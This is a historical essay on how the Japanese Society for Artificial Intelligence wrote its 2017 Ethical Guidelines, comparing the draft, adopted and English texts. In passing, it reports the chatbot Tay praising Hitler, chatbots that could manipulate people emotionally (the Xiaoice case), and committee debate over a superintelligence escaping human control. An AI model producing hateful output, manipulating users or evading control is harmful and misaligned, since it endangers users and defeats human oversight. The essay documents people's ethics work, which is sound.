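# How the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Wrote Its Ethical Guidelines, 2015–2017

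## Why did Japan's AI researchers decide to write a code of ethics?

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is the learned society of Japan's AI researchers. In February 2017 it announced that its board had approved the JSAI Ethical Guidelines, nine articles of professional ethics for its members. The last, Article 9, extends the rules to AI itself. An AI must be able to follow them as JSAI members do if it is to become a member of society or something similar. JSAI's Ethics Committee wrote the guidelines, though JSAI had set up the committee in 2014 without any stated plan to write a code.

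JSAI was founded in 1986. It publishes a journal every two months and holds a national conference every early summer. The society was drawn into a public dispute because of the journal shortly before the committee was formed, and the committee later used the conference as its public platform.

The committee had nine members by June 2016, according to *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), a set of JSAI slides by the committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo. Matsuo works on deep learning and web mining at the University of Tokyo. Four more members were AI researchers: Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics and Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University. Nishida and Hori were both past presidents of JSAI. The other four came from outside AI research. Satoshi Hase writes science fiction, much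 of it about AI in the near future. Makoto Shiono, a director of the consultancy Industrial Growth Platform, advises companies and governments on strategy. Arisa Ema studies the relation of science and technology to society, and Katsue Nagakura is a science writer. Neither Ema nor Nagakura is listed as present at the committee's February 2015 meeting or on its conference panel that June, so they probably joined later.

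### The cover dispute

JSAI's journal changed its name from "Journal of JSAI" to "Artificial Intelligence" with the January 2014 issue, when Matsuo was editor-in-chief. In *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal of JSAI*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) explained that the public had little interest in JSAI but a good deal of interest in AI, and that they wanted readers beyond the profession. They also thought that the field might have handled its 1980s boom badly and should do better this time.

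The journal got a new cover along with its new name. JSAI ran an open competition, received about 100 designs in four weeks and put them to a vote of its directors, the journal's editors and the public. The winning design came first with the editors and the public and second with the directors. It showed a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable plugged into her back. Matsuo and Kurihara described the idea as a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent. They admitted they had worried about whether the picture suited an academic journal, but they chose it because people would notice it and pick up the issue.

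Critics began attacking the journal's cover as sexist in late December 2013, although the journal sold only 3,000 to 3,500 copies. On 9 January 2014 the editor-in-chief and his deputy apologised. AFP reported the next day, in *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014), that they denied any intention to discriminate but accepted that the design could be read as suggesting that women should do the cleaning. The March issue carried a special feature on the dispute, for which the editors went outside the field. In *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*, Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014) wrote from the standpoint of visual representation studies. A year later, Osawa (2015) was still summarising the arguments in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*, which presented another redesign.

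Did the dispute cause the code? *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a scholarly history based on policy documents and interviews, puts the case most firmly. It calls Japan's first official work on AI ethics "the direct result of a sexism debacle" and credits Ema with persuading JSAI to set up the committee. For the lobbying it cites the committee's own article of 2015 and a later piece by Ema. (The history is less sure on membership. It gives the committee's novelist as Taiyo Fujii, where JSAI's lists of 2015 and 2016 have Hase.)

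Some of the people involved also connect the two events. Matsuo went from editing the journal to chairing the committee within the same year. Hattori became interested in AI and society because of the public reaction to the "cover problem", according to his biographical note in a 2016 journal article by the committee. He and others started a study group called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility. Ema, according to her note in the same article, helped start that group in 2014, and from 2015 to 2017 she ran a research project, *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems*, to get AI researchers talking with social scientists and humanities scholars.

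Matsuo gave a slightly different account in the afterword to his book *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (2015) ("Will AI surpass humans?"). He conceded that the cover had lacked thought, and added that, for good or ill, it had taught many people the term "artificial intelligence". By the time his term as editor ended in June 2014, he could see a boom coming, driven by deep learning, and he feared that it would overheat and end in another "winter", a period when interest in the field collapses. He thought that steering the boom might be a job for someone who had just finished as editor. He did not mention the Ethics Committee in the afterword or present this work as a way of making amends for the cover.

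The committee's joint article did not mention the cover either. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), which includes Hattori's note, opens with a fatal Tesla crash, Microsoft's chatbot Tay praising Hitler, and public worry about jobs. The crash and the Tay incident both happened in 2016, so they cannot explain why the committee was founded in 2014. The dispute over the cover is the best available explanation for why JSAI had an ethics committee so early, but it explains the code much less well. The February 2015 minutes and the report of the June 2015 session mention neither the cover nor gender, and the Guidelines also left out gender, as critics later complained.

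### February 2015: a statement for citizens

The committee held its second meeting at the University of Tokyo on 9 February 2015. Its minutes, JSAI's *第２回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016), did not go online until 5 June 2016, the day before the date on the draft code. Eight people attended: Nishida, Takeda, Hase, Hattori, Shiono, Matsuo, a secretary, and Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications, who had signed the journal's preface with Matsuo.

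They began with two American projects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had published an open letter on research priorities for AI, and Stanford University had begun its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The members then discussed a statement of their own. They thought it should cover the effects of AI on society at large, since ethics was only one item in the open letter. They considered addressing it either to AI researchers or to citizens, including researchers. According to the minutes, citizens were "probably" the better choice.

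The statement was meant to make researchers or citizens aware of effects of AI that they could not see. The members' main example was that society might be coming to value quick judgement from a broad range of information over the ability to think slowly. They thought such a change in the kind of intelligence people need would directly affect human dignity, and they regarded the effect on jobs as indirect by comparison. They also preferred to speak of living alongside machines, which they considered a Japanese attitude, rather than of technology determining what society becomes.

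Members disagreed about the singularity, a term with several definitions. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised it, uses it to mean a point, which he expects around 2045, after which exponentially improving technologies advance with sudden speed. The related fear is that an intelligence will rewrite itself and escape human control. Some members saw no prospect of a machine that could truly design itself, at least within about ten years. Others thought this did not matter, because the threat was a superintelligence that nobody could understand or control, however it came about. All accepted that a singularity was possible within 100 years, the period covered by the Stanford study. One suggestion was to keep short-term and long-term questions separate.

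### June 2015: the open discussion in Hakodate

On 1 June 2015 the committee held the first of its yearly open discussions, as a session of JSAI's annual conference at Future University Hakodate. The lecture hall was full, and JSAI's president, Hitoshi Matsubara, joined in. JSAI's report on the session, *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016), is organized around three questions that Matsuo put to the panel.

He first asked whether AI would increase or reduce the number of jobs. The panel largely agreed that work would not disappear, but that the mix of work would change and individuals would find it harder to keep their skills current. Shiono expected less work of the kind that counts towards GDP and more gardening and volunteering. Nishida predicted that demand would collapse for people who do a bit of everything, such as university professors.

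Regulation divided them more.

| Speaker | Position in 2015 | Should AI be regulated? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitoshi Matsubara | President of JSAI | No, or there is no way to do it (one answer reported for him and Takeda together) |
| Hideaki Takeda | National Institute of Informatics | As Matsubara |
| Hiroshi Yamakawa | Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Its use, to some degree |
| Toyoaki Nishida | Kyoto University | Humans should keep the final evaluation of people and the important decisions about human society |
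| Hiromitsu Hattori | Ritsumeikan University | Yes, where a risk is visible |
| Satoshi Kurihara | University of Electro-Communications | Yes, where it looks reasonable on present thinking, though humans will change too |
| Satoshi Hase | Novelist | Possibly, for risky uses, until society is ready to accept them |
| Makoto Shiono | Industrial Growth Platform | It depends on the purpose, and on who regulates |

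Hori also sat on the panel, but the report attributes no answers to him. Shiono's reply differed from the others. He compared the question to asking whether to regulate telephones or the internet after a crime, and warned that rules reflect the intentions and power of whoever makes them, so regulators might use AI themselves while keeping it from everyone else. Nobody called for a general ban, but the AI researchers were divided on whether there should be rules. Hattori and Kurihara leaned towards them, while Matsubara and Takeda did not.

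Matsuo also asked what mattered most for members of an ethics committee in AI's relationship with society if AI was to develop. This wording made AI's development the goal, and several answers were about communication. Hattori wanted to convey, through dialogue with the humanities and society, that AI is not frightening. Hase wanted to make AI's impact easier to accept. Nishida thought JSAI should describe AI's possibilities, merits and drawbacks concretely so that people could share them. Shiono raised the gap between people who can use AI and those who cannot.

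Takeda's answer is closest to the later code. He argued that AI that designs itself would not appear for another 20 years or so. Until then every AI would have a designer, so it was the designer's ethics that needed careful thought. He also called for care because artefacts, unlike living things, have not gone through a process of selection and may therefore do harm.

The argument rests on the more sceptical of the February positions but extends its horizon from ten years to 20. A member who feared an uncontrollable superintelligence could accept that designers will be around for decades and still think their good conduct would not be enough. Takeda's reasoning also suggests that a code could address designers directly, without a regulator, which would have suited a panel that could not agree on regulation. This connection to a code is an inference, since the Hakodate report does not mention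 one and Takeda did not propose one there.

### From a statement to a code

In 2015 the journal published an article on the committee's work (volume 30, number 3) and a two-page report of the Hakodate session (volume 30, number 6). A year after Hakodate the plan had changed, and JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)*, the "Code of Ethics for AI Researchers (draft)" of 6 June 2016, applied to everyone who researches or develops AI.

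Matsuo gave his reasons in the June 2016 slides, under a heading about the committee's sense of crisis. He wrote that the ethical questions were very hard because even the definition of AI was unclear and forecasts of its progress varied widely. Japan was also in an AI boom, and at any moment somebody outside the AI community might publish something like "three laws of AI" without proper thought. The phrase recalls the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Matsuo did not want AI ethics to be exploited for politics or marketing. To prevent that, he argued, researchers needed to make themselves heard in society, and a code for researchers was one way to do it. He presented the code as something concrete that people could say yes or no to.

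He did not say which outsiders he had in mind, but the committee was certainly following several. In Japan, Matsuo and colleagues listed a study group under the communications ministry, at work since 2015, and a Cabinet Office panel on AI and human society that had started in May 2016. Abroad, they named AI100, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Japanese panels may have been part of the worry, but Matsuo and Ema both appear as members of the Cabinet Office panel in *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第４回）* (2016), the record of its meeting that September.

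At the end of their 2016 article, Matsuo and colleagues wrote that they had long wished for a "three laws of AI" as simple as Asimov's, but had found the issues too many and too varied to reduce to such rules. In May 2017, according to JSAI, Matsuo told an open discussion that the committee had tried to settle what AI ethics is and had found it "difficult to come up with a uniform conclusion". A code for researchers did not require a uniform conclusion, because people who disagreed about the singularity could still agree on how a researcher ought to behave.

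The article also gives a more principled argument. Most of the experts on the committee dismissed the idea that AI itself was the danger, at least with present technology. They thought the people involved with AI were a more realistic and immediate risk, because people choose what it is used for. Police in Dallas, for example, had just killed a suspect with a remote-controlled robot carrying a bomb. Conversational programs might learn to manipulate people emotionally into buying something, doing something wrong or falling in love. The members wrote that, whatever their values should be, people who use or develop AI need a proper sense of ethics, and described the draft code as a first step towards that.

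This is Takeda's thought from Hakodate with examples added, and it probably did shape the choice of a code. But it is weaker evidence of motive than the slides, because the members wrote it after the draft was out, and the Dallas killing took place a month after the draft's date. The slides come from the same month as the draft, and the worry in them is about who would speak first.

Citizens remained part of the plan throughout. In February 2015 the committee was already considering researchers as one possible audience, and in June 2016 Matsuo still defined its mission as clarifying AI's good and bad effects and discussing them with society. When he introduced the finished Guidelines in February 2017, Matsuo (2017) wrote of a duty to use JSAI members' expertise to lead the discussion in Japan.

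## What did the June 2016 draft say, and how was it debated?

The Ethics Committee met four times between the Hakodate session and the release of its draft code: in October 2015, twice in March 2016, and on 1 June 2016. JSAI's list of the committee's meetings links to no minutes for these four, so it is unclear who proposed which article and what the members rejected. The draft the committee took to the annual conference in Kitakyushu on 6 June was already version 3.1.

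The June 2016 draft begins with a notice that its wording was provisional. The committee had prepared the draft to collect opinions at the open discussion, and it did not represent JSAI's official views or intentions.

### The preamble and the pledge

The committee predicted in the preamble to JSAI's draft that AI would play a large part in the economy, politics, industry, government, education and medicine, sometimes in ways people could not see. Because AI is general-purpose and potentially autonomous, it might affect people in areas its developers had not foreseen, and their work might harm society, intentionally or not. The committee concluded that developers should act ethically, by their own conscience and good sense, as members of a highly skilled profession. They should treat people without expert knowledge with respect and imagination, and pay constant attention to how society judges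 their work. Nobody was to justify their conduct by citing only one part of the ethics code.

The preamble ends by saying that the code should apply to every AI researcher and developer, and that they swear to obey it. This is a large group, because the committee counted operating AI systems and training researchers as part of their work. JSAI had no authority over non-members, and the draft contains no complaints procedure or penalty, so the pledge could bind people only by conscience. It was also odd to ask a whole field to make this pledge before JSAI had adopted the text itself.

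### The ten articles

| Draft article | What AI researchers and developers must or should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest; protect basic human rights; respect cultural diversity; remove threats to human safety when designing, developing or operating AI |
| 2. Honest conduct | Make no false or unclear claims; explain the technical limits and problems of AI systems |
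| 3. Fairness | Not discriminate by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation, disability or the like; recognise that AI may create new inequalities; do their best to let everyone use AI on equal terms |
| 4. Constant self-improvement | Keep developing their abilities |
| 5. Verification and warning | Examine the results of the AI they have developed; warn society of potential dangers |
| 6. Enlightening society | Work to improve public understanding; enlighten society about what AI can and cannot do; speak up where society is mistaken |
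| 7. Compliance with law | Obey laws and regulations; respect intellectual property, contracts and agreements; take responsibility where they judge that the law does not fit the technology |
| 8. Respect for others | Not harm others or use AI with intent to harm; not enter systems or data without permission; minimise possible harm and repair unintended harm |
| 9. Respect for others' privacy | Use personal information only for its original purpose unless the person consents; keep it confidential |
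| 10. Accountability | Confront people who misuse AI and prevent the misuse; people who discover or report misuse must not suffer for it |

Much of this is ordinary professional ethics. The list in draft article 3 includes sex, which had been the issue in the dispute over the journal's cover. In draft article 9, the committee required "AI researchers and developers and systems that contain AI" to respect the privacy of others, the only place in the draft where it gave a duty to the technology as well as to people.

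Other articles require much more. Draft article 5 requires developers to warn society of potential dangers, but the committee did not specify how likely or serious a danger must be, or whom to tell. A warning might breach a company engineer's confidentiality agreement, and draft article 7 requires respect for contracts. The draft has no rule for deciding which duty comes first.

The heading of draft article 6 uses the word *keimō*, "enlightenment", which implies that one side has knowledge and the other lacks it. This fits poorly with the preamble's appeal for respect towards non-experts. Under the article, developers must try to improve public understanding of AI and, where society has a wrong idea of it, argue for what they themselves believe to be right. On some questions, developers following this rule would have contradicted one another. In 2015, for example, the committee's own members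 disagreed about whether a self-designing machine was worth worrying about.

Draft article 7 is the hardest to interpret. Under it, developers who judge on ethical grounds that current law does not fit the technology must take responsibility as professionals for their actions and the results. This could mean that they may depart from the law if they accept responsibility for the results, or that they must obey the law but cannot use it as an excuse. The committee gave no example in the draft, but one in the article that JSAI published that September could illustrate the difference. Japanese officials set speed limits partly according to a road's lanes, junctions and roadside buildings, whereas a self-driving car could calculate a safe speed from the weather and the number of pedestrians at that moment. A developer who let such a car exceed the limit when it was safe would comply with the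 code on the first reading but breach it on the second.

Under draft article 8, developers who unintentionally harm someone should remedy the damage or, if that is difficult, take steps to reduce it. This duty applies even if the developers were not careless and nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Despite its heading, draft article 10 is mostly about holding other people to account. Developers who find somebody misusing AI must demand an explanation, and if the explanation is not legitimate, they must act to prevent the misuse. This duty also covers systems the developer did not build. The article protects whistleblowers too, but it makes nobody in particular responsible for protecting them. Employers are often best placed to punish whistleblowers, but the code addresses individual researchers and developers, not companies.

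### Tutiya at the open discussion

The committee presented the draft on the first day of the conference. News organisations covered it despite the notice that it was provisional. JSAI's journal later mentioned coverage by the broadcaster NHK and many others, and cited a report in the business newspaper Nikkei whose headline stressed a strong demand for safety.

The guest speaker was the philosopher Shun Tutiya, of Japan's national institution for academic degrees and university reform. His two slides, which JSAI put online, are titled "'The ethics of AI'?" On the first, he argued that AI researchers must not yet talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for the results of their research, and because they were only one element of a society that has AI in it. He concluded from each point that a code was indispensable. He added that researchers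 are citizens too, and that a code would let them show that they understood the ethics of citizens and were willing to present expert knowledge in a form others could follow. He said they needed to declare that they were not a cult, and compared this declaration to the Hippocratic oath.

The "yet" depends on the first of these points, since that objection to researchers speaking disappears once they have settled their own responsibilities. Researchers will always be one group among many, so the second point is better taken as a reason for modesty than for silence. Matsuo had argued for a code as a way for researchers to make themselves heard before outsiders did, while Tutiya thought they owed society a code before they spoke at all. The two agreed on the next step but differed about what would entitle researchers to lead the discussion afterwards.

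On the second slide Tutiya wrote that the main purpose of a code was to show that AI research takes place as part of society. He then sorted the draft's articles by whether researchers owe each duty as citizens or as experts. As citizens, they must do no harm (article 8), obey the law (7), respect privacy (9) and be fair (3). Their duties as experts are honesty (2), verification and warning (5), enlightening the public (6), accountability (10) and self-improvement (4). He put the first article, on contributing to humanity, in neither group. He also found overlaps and confusion that needed tidying up.

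Tutiya wanted what he called a "meta clause", requiring people to obey the code and to make others obey it. The draft's preamble included a pledge to obey the code, but none of the ten articles covered compliance, and nothing in the draft required people to make others comply.

He also thought the code could be rearranged around what is special about AI, and here he wrote "the machine question", in English and without explanation. Philosophers use the phrase for the question of whether machines can have moral responsibilities or be owed moral consideration, which a code for surgeons or bridge engineers doesn't need to address. If Tutiya meant it in this sense, he was pointing to a gap in the draft, which, apart from the stray wording on privacy, gives duties only to humans.

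Finally, he advised against declaring things that cannot be done and suggested leaving concrete detail to separate guidelines for action. He evidently applied this advice to draft article 6 during the session, because an audience member mentioned that he had said enlightening society was impossible.

In his English statement of February 2017, Matsuo recalled a friendlier side of the talk. He quoted Tutiya as praising JSAI for issuing such guidelines, because the public worries about what AI researchers might do and needs to know that "they are not mad scientists". This fits the remark on the slides about a cult. Matsuo did not mention Tutiya's criticisms, so the quotation alone makes Tutiya sound more satisfied with the draft than he was.

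### Comments from the hall

The audience could send comments through a Google form during the session. JSAI published more than 20 of them without names, though some people gave a field or an occupation. Twelve people wrote the replies: the nine committee members, Tutiya, and two observers, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Satoshi Kurihara. Each typed their personal views into a shared document afterwards, and JSAI did not edit out disagreements between them.

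Many of the comments were about AI in general. Someone in manufacturing, who was not a JSAI member, said losing work to AI felt like a very immediate danger and asked what the panel thought. A person from the media said companies were already paying for products without being sure they were AI, and feared the public might come to see the whole field as a fraud. This commenter wanted the committee to define how sellers should specify what an AI product does, in enough detail for a buyer to recognise potential dangers.

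The debate also covered who was responsible for what. One person asked whom the term "AI researcher" covered. Another thought that the maker of a system should not be held responsible for a customer who buys it and feeds it data.

The comments on the draft itself were more pointed. One commenter found it too detailed to remember and suggested treating fairness, respect for others and privacy as branches of obeying the law. Tutiya had assigned these same four articles to citizens. The proposal would have shortened the code but weakened it, since a developer can treat people unfairly without breaking any law.

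A legal philosopher disagreed with Tutiya about enlightening the public, arguing that the wording did no harm because it only obliged researchers to try. The philosopher thought the real problem was the duty to repair damage, which was impossible to fulfil, and that much else in the draft was unachievable too. The criticism of the repair duty is a little unfair, because the committee had provided for cases where repair is difficult. But nothing in the text limits how much damage an individual developer might have to repair.

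A radiologist asked how the privacy article would apply to collecting diagnostic images to build an automatic diagnosis system, and thought such use acceptable if the patients stayed anonymous. The radiologist, a member of an ethics review board at a radiology institute, also warned that the board had adopted very rigid rules at the start and then needed several years to change them.

A knowledge engineer thought the duty to prevent misuse in draft article 10 was much too strong. The engineer compared releasing open-source software to making a hammer, whose maker could hardly build in a safeguard against every use. Another commenter wanted the article to go further and lay down a clear process, because without a legal basis nobody could stop the misuse through the courts. Both had noticed that the committee was requiring developers to prevent misuse without giving them any power to do so.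 The hammer comparison is more persuasive for code that anyone can copy than for a service that a developer runs and can switch off.

### The online consultation

On the day of the session, the committee opened its own website under JSAI's Japanese name, 人工知能学会. It posted the draft on 7 June and the presentations on 9 June. On 30 June it added a report of the session and the replies to comments. Ema and Nagakura also wrote an account of the session for the journal (volume 31, number 6).

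Much less is known about the online comments. Matsuo wrote that the committee opened the draft to online feedback soon after the conference, and that it also received important commentaries from specialists in ethics and from JSAI's editorial committee. Neither his account nor JSAI's dated notices give a closing date, the number of responses, or the identities of the specialists. It is also unclear whether the people who commented online were mostly JSAI members, and whether they raised the same objections as the audience in Kitakyushu.

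### The September 2016 article

While the draft was out for comment, the nine members set out their shared position in an article published in JSAI's journal in September. They noted that the article was based on the committee's discussions and that they had more or less agreed on its contents, so it is a better guide to the committee's view than the personal replies of June.

They sorted the debate over AI and ethics into four groups of issues:

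- the risks of AI itself, including the singularity and the way people feel about it
- the ethics of the people who use or develop AI
- its effects on society, such as those on jobs and education
- law, rights, ethical norms and the shape of society

They were mostly dismissive of the first group. They wrote that nobody had found a workable way to build an AI that rewrites itself into something better, and they quoted well-known researchers who shared their doubts. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had said that people confuse intelligence with traits that humans evolved, such as the will to survive or to dominate others.

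This argument relies on what experts knew how to build in 2016, and the members conceded that it is hard to prove the absence of a risk and that experts have misjudged technologies before. They also found the dangers described in a paper on accidents by Google researchers convincing, even from an expert's point of view. For example, a designer may give a system the wrong objective, or a system may explore carelessly while it is learning. Such accidents need neither a self-improving machine nor a malicious user, so they don't fit neatly into either category. The draft code covers them mainly through the duties to verify results and to repair unintended harm.

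The members still put human misuse first, as the more realistic and urgent risk. Their Dallas example is weak because, as they admitted, a remote-controlled robot might not count as AI. They used it to call for early international discussion of AI in warfare, and suggested that Japan might become known for using AI for peace. Their example of emotional manipulation is stronger. A television documentary had shown a Chinese man who fell in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it. The members asked how far to respect people's choices once technology can steer them, a question this case raises even if nobody intended the man's attachment. The draft code has no article on manipulation, although the general ban on harming others might cover some cases.

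On jobs, the members preferred the consultancy McKinsey's finding that AI removes tasks rather than whole occupations. When automatic ticket gates arrived, for example, station staff stopped punching tickets but kept their jobs. On law, the members asked who owns a model trained on other people's data, and whether people might need a right to have small offences overlooked once cameras can detect them all. They also raised the idea of an "artificial person", a legal status for AI similar to a company's. They thought the whole discussion was ultimately about what kind of society people want, and hoped more scholars from the humanities and social sciences would join it.

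The draft code belonged to the second group, the ethics of the people involved. The members wrote that they planned to take in a range of opinions before finalizing it. The committee met again on 26 September.

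## What changed between the draft and the adopted text?

The Ethics Committee had a revised draft ready by December 2016. On 28 February 2017, JSAI announced that its board had approved the Guidelines, after voting them down once. By then JSAI had renamed the text and reworded many of its duties as things to endeavour to do.

### The December revision and the board

JSAI's accounts differ on the order of events. In his English statement of 28 February, Matsuo (2017) placed the comments from ethics specialists and the journal's editorial committee before the December revision. He wrote that the revised version "now constitutes" the Guidelines, which would mean that the text hardly changed after December.

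The Japanese statement of the same date gives a different order of events, judging by a Korean translation on the website of South Korea's National Institute for Bioethics Policy. In that translation, JSAI reported that the committee settled a revised draft code in December, then sought opinions "once again", this time from the specialists and the editors, and made further changes before the approval.

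Matsuo described much the same sequence of events, in Japanese, at the next open discussion on 24 May 2017. JSAI's detailed report of that session, *【開催報告(詳細版)】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論:人工知能学会 倫理委員会」* (2017), includes his talk. He said the committee revised the text in December, received comments from the editorial committee, the board and others, and then revised it again. The board approved the result in February.

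The Japanese order is more credible because two committee members described the board's part in the changes. Takeda told the May session that "should" had become "strive to" during the board's discussions, so that the articles would not be obligations. Matsuo, closing the session, recalled that it had been hard to get the text out, that the committee could not agree, that people complained, and that the board at one point rejected it. He did not say when or why the board rejected it. Takeda's remark suggests that the board objected to the obligations, but neither man connected the rejection with the softer wording. Both spoke in the panel discussion, which JSAI left out of its English report of the session.

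The committee does not seem to have published the December revision, so most of the changes cannot be dated with certainty. JSAI's dated notices on the committee's website skip from 30 June 2016 to 28 February 2017. The new name can be dated because both February statements call the December text a code, so JSAI must have started calling it "guidelines" in the last three months or so before adoption. At least some of the softer verbs also came from the board's discussions.

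### Where the ten articles went

JSAI reduced the ten draft articles to seven through three mergers and added two new ones. The table compares the Japanese texts of the draft and the adopted Guidelines.

| Draft article, June 2016 | Article in the Guidelines | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | 1. Contribution to humanity | Adds human dignity; members strive to remove threats to human safety |
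| 2. Honest conduct | 6. Honest conduct | Adds that AI has a large effect on society; no longer calls explaining its limits a duty |
| 3. Fairness | 4. Fairness | Drops the list of grounds of discrimination |
| 4. Constant self-improvement | 8. Dialogue with society and self-improvement | Adds support for others who want to improve |
| 5. Verification and warning | 7. Responsibility to society | Almost identical wording |
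| 6. Enlightening society | 8. Dialogue with society and self-improvement | Learning from society replaces enlightening it |
| 7. Compliance with law | 2. Compliance with law | Drops the clause on law that does not fit the technology |
| 8. Respect for others | 2. Compliance with law | Keeps the bans on harm; drops unauthorised access and the duties to minimise and repair harm |
| 9. Respect for others' privacy | 3. Respect for others' privacy | Relevant law replaces specific rules on purpose, consent and confidentiality |
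| 10. Accountability | 7. Responsibility to society | Members strive to prevent misuse and protect whistleblowers; drops the demand for an explanation |
| None | 5. Safety | New |
| None | 9. Request for AI to comply with ethics | New |

The draft discussed safety mostly in terms of threats to humanity as a whole. Article 5 of the adopted text relates it more closely to everyday engineering. Under this article, members recognise their responsibility for the safety and control of AI. They pay constant attention to safety, controllability and any necessary confidentiality, and strive to give users suitable information and warnings. This partly meets the audience's 2016 request for clearer product specifications. It also covers accidents better than the draft, which had no article on keeping a system under control.

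### From duties to endeavours

The June title used *kōryō*, a code or statement of principles, and the final title uses *shishin*, a guideline. JSAI also narrowed the scope from every "AI researcher and developer" in the draft articles to only "JSAI members" in Articles 1 to 8 of the final text. In the June preamble, AI researchers and developers "swear to obey" the code, while in the final one, members only "keep in mind" that they should act with the Guidelines as their guide.

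The verbs changed in a similar way. The ten draft articles contain 14 expressions of obligation, such as "must", "should" or "have a duty to", while Articles 1 to 8 of the adopted text contain four. The verb *tsutomeru*, "to strive", occurs once in the draft articles and seven times in the final ones. For example, draft article 1 says developers "must eliminate" threats to human safety when they design, develop or operate AI, while adopted Article 1 says they "strive to eliminate" them. The new wording is easier to justify, since no individual researcher can remove every such threat. It also makes a breach much harder to identify, because almost anyone can say they tried.

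Takeda's account of the change is slightly off. The word he remembered, "should", occurs only twice in the draft articles, and the adopted text omits both clauses. "Strive to" mostly replaced "must". Takeda may have been simplifying, or thinking of the December revision, which could have used "should" more often.

The preamble, by contrast, became firmer. In the June draft, developers "should" act ethically by their own conscience and good sense. In the adopted text, AI researchers "must" act ethically and learn humbly from society. The firmest language is therefore in the preamble, where the demands are so general that anyone would probably agree with them.

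JSAI also changed its description of the danger. The June preamble had warned of harm that developers neither foresaw nor intended. The final preamble says that AI will make people's lives much richer and that the risk lies in "abuse or misuse". This is closer to the committee's September 2016 article, which put human misuse first. The adopted text addresses unintended harm mainly in Article 5 and in the duty to verify results.

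### Learning from the public

Draft article 6, on enlightening society, changed more in spirit than any other. Article 8 of the adopted text drops the word *keimō* (enlightenment) and the duty to correct society's mistaken ideas about AI. Under Article 8, members strive to deepen society's understanding of AI, but also accept that society has "various voices" and learn earnestly from it.

This removes the condescension, but it also leaves members with no specific duty to speak when they think the public is frightened of something imaginary. They have only the general aim of improving understanding, whereas Article 7 still requires them to warn the public when they think it underestimates a danger. This was a real concession, because in 2015 several of the committee's own members had wanted above all to reassure people about AI.

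### What disappeared

The draft listed grounds of discrimination, including sex, but the adopted Guidelines do not. Under Article 4, members take care "not to discriminate" in developing AI. This general ban can cover more cases than a list, but it gives developers less guidance on what to check for.

The adopted text also drops the clause on laws that do not fit the technology, so developers can no longer use it to justify departing from the law. Article 2 simply requires members to respect the laws and regulations on research and development.

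JSAI kept the ban on damaging other people's information or property but dropped the separate ban on entering their systems or data without permission. In June the committee had treated such access as equivalent to harm. Somebody who breaks into a system without taking or damaging anything might no longer violate Article 2's ban on harm, although the law on computer access could still apply.

JSAI also dropped the duty to repair unintended harm and the duty to reduce the damage where repair is difficult. This answers the legal philosopher's objection that the repair duty was impossible to fulfil, but JSAI could instead have limited the duty to damage that a developer could reasonably repair. Under the Guidelines, members should look for dangers and warn about them, but they have no particular duty when their systems have already hurt someone.

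JSAI replaced the draft's privacy rules about purpose and consent with a reference to the law. Article 3 requires proper handling of personal information under the relevant laws and regulations, so the answer to the radiologist's question about diagnostic images now depends on what those laws allow. JSAI also removed the phrase that gave "systems that contain AI" their own duty to respect privacy. In the final text, only Article 9 places a requirement on AI.

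### What stayed binding

Only four obligations are left in Articles 1 to 8. Members must respect the law, intellectual property and their agreements with others. They must not damage other people's information or property. They must also handle personal information properly and warn society of potential dangers.

The first three mostly cover what the law already requires. The duty to warn goes further, and JSAI kept its wording almost unchanged in the revision. Under it, members examine the results of the AI they have developed and "must sound the alarm" to society about potential dangers. JSAI still did not specify how serious a danger has to be before members must warn about it, or whether the duty outweighs an engineer's confidentiality agreement.

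The rest of Article 7 is weaker than in the draft. Members no longer have to confront people who misuse AI and demand an explanation. Instead, they strive to prevent misuse and to see that people who discover or report it do not suffer. The softer duty to prevent misuse meets the objection the knowledge engineer raised in 2016, but the new wording also gives whistleblowers less protection.

### The English version

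JSAI published the official English version on 3 May 2017, about nine weeks after it announced the approval. The English is noticeably stricter than the adopted Japanese text. The Korean translation on JSAI's website, whose file name includes the date 3 March 2017, follows the Japanese much more closely.

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, JSAI's official English text, repeatedly matches the June 2016 draft in places where the English differs from the adopted Japanese.

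| Passage | June 2016 draft | Adopted Japanese text | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, commitment | "swear to obey" | "keep in mind" | "undertake and comply" |
| Article 1, threats to safety | "must eliminate" | "strive to eliminate" | "need to eliminate" |
| Article 1, what members protect | Human rights | Human rights and dignity | Human rights |
| Article 4, effects of AI | "New" unfairness and gaps | Unfairness and gaps | Inequality "which did not exist before" |
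| Article 4, access to AI | Do their best; AI as a "resource" | Strive; no "resource" | "to the best of their ability"; AI as a "resource" |
| Article 6, explaining AI's limits | "have a duty to explain" | "explain" | "are obliged to explain" |
| Article 7, heading | "Accountability" (draft article 10) | "Responsibility to society" | "Accountability and Social Responsibility" |
| Article 7, whistleblowers | Must not suffer | Strive to see that they do not suffer | "there shall be no loss suffered" |

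These eight differences probably arose because the translators worked from an earlier version of the text and nobody fully updated the translation to match what the board had passed. One careless translator could explain a few of them, but hardly all. The earlier version cannot have been the June draft, because the English has nine articles in the final order, addresses JSAI members and includes Article 9. It may have been the December revision or something close to it.

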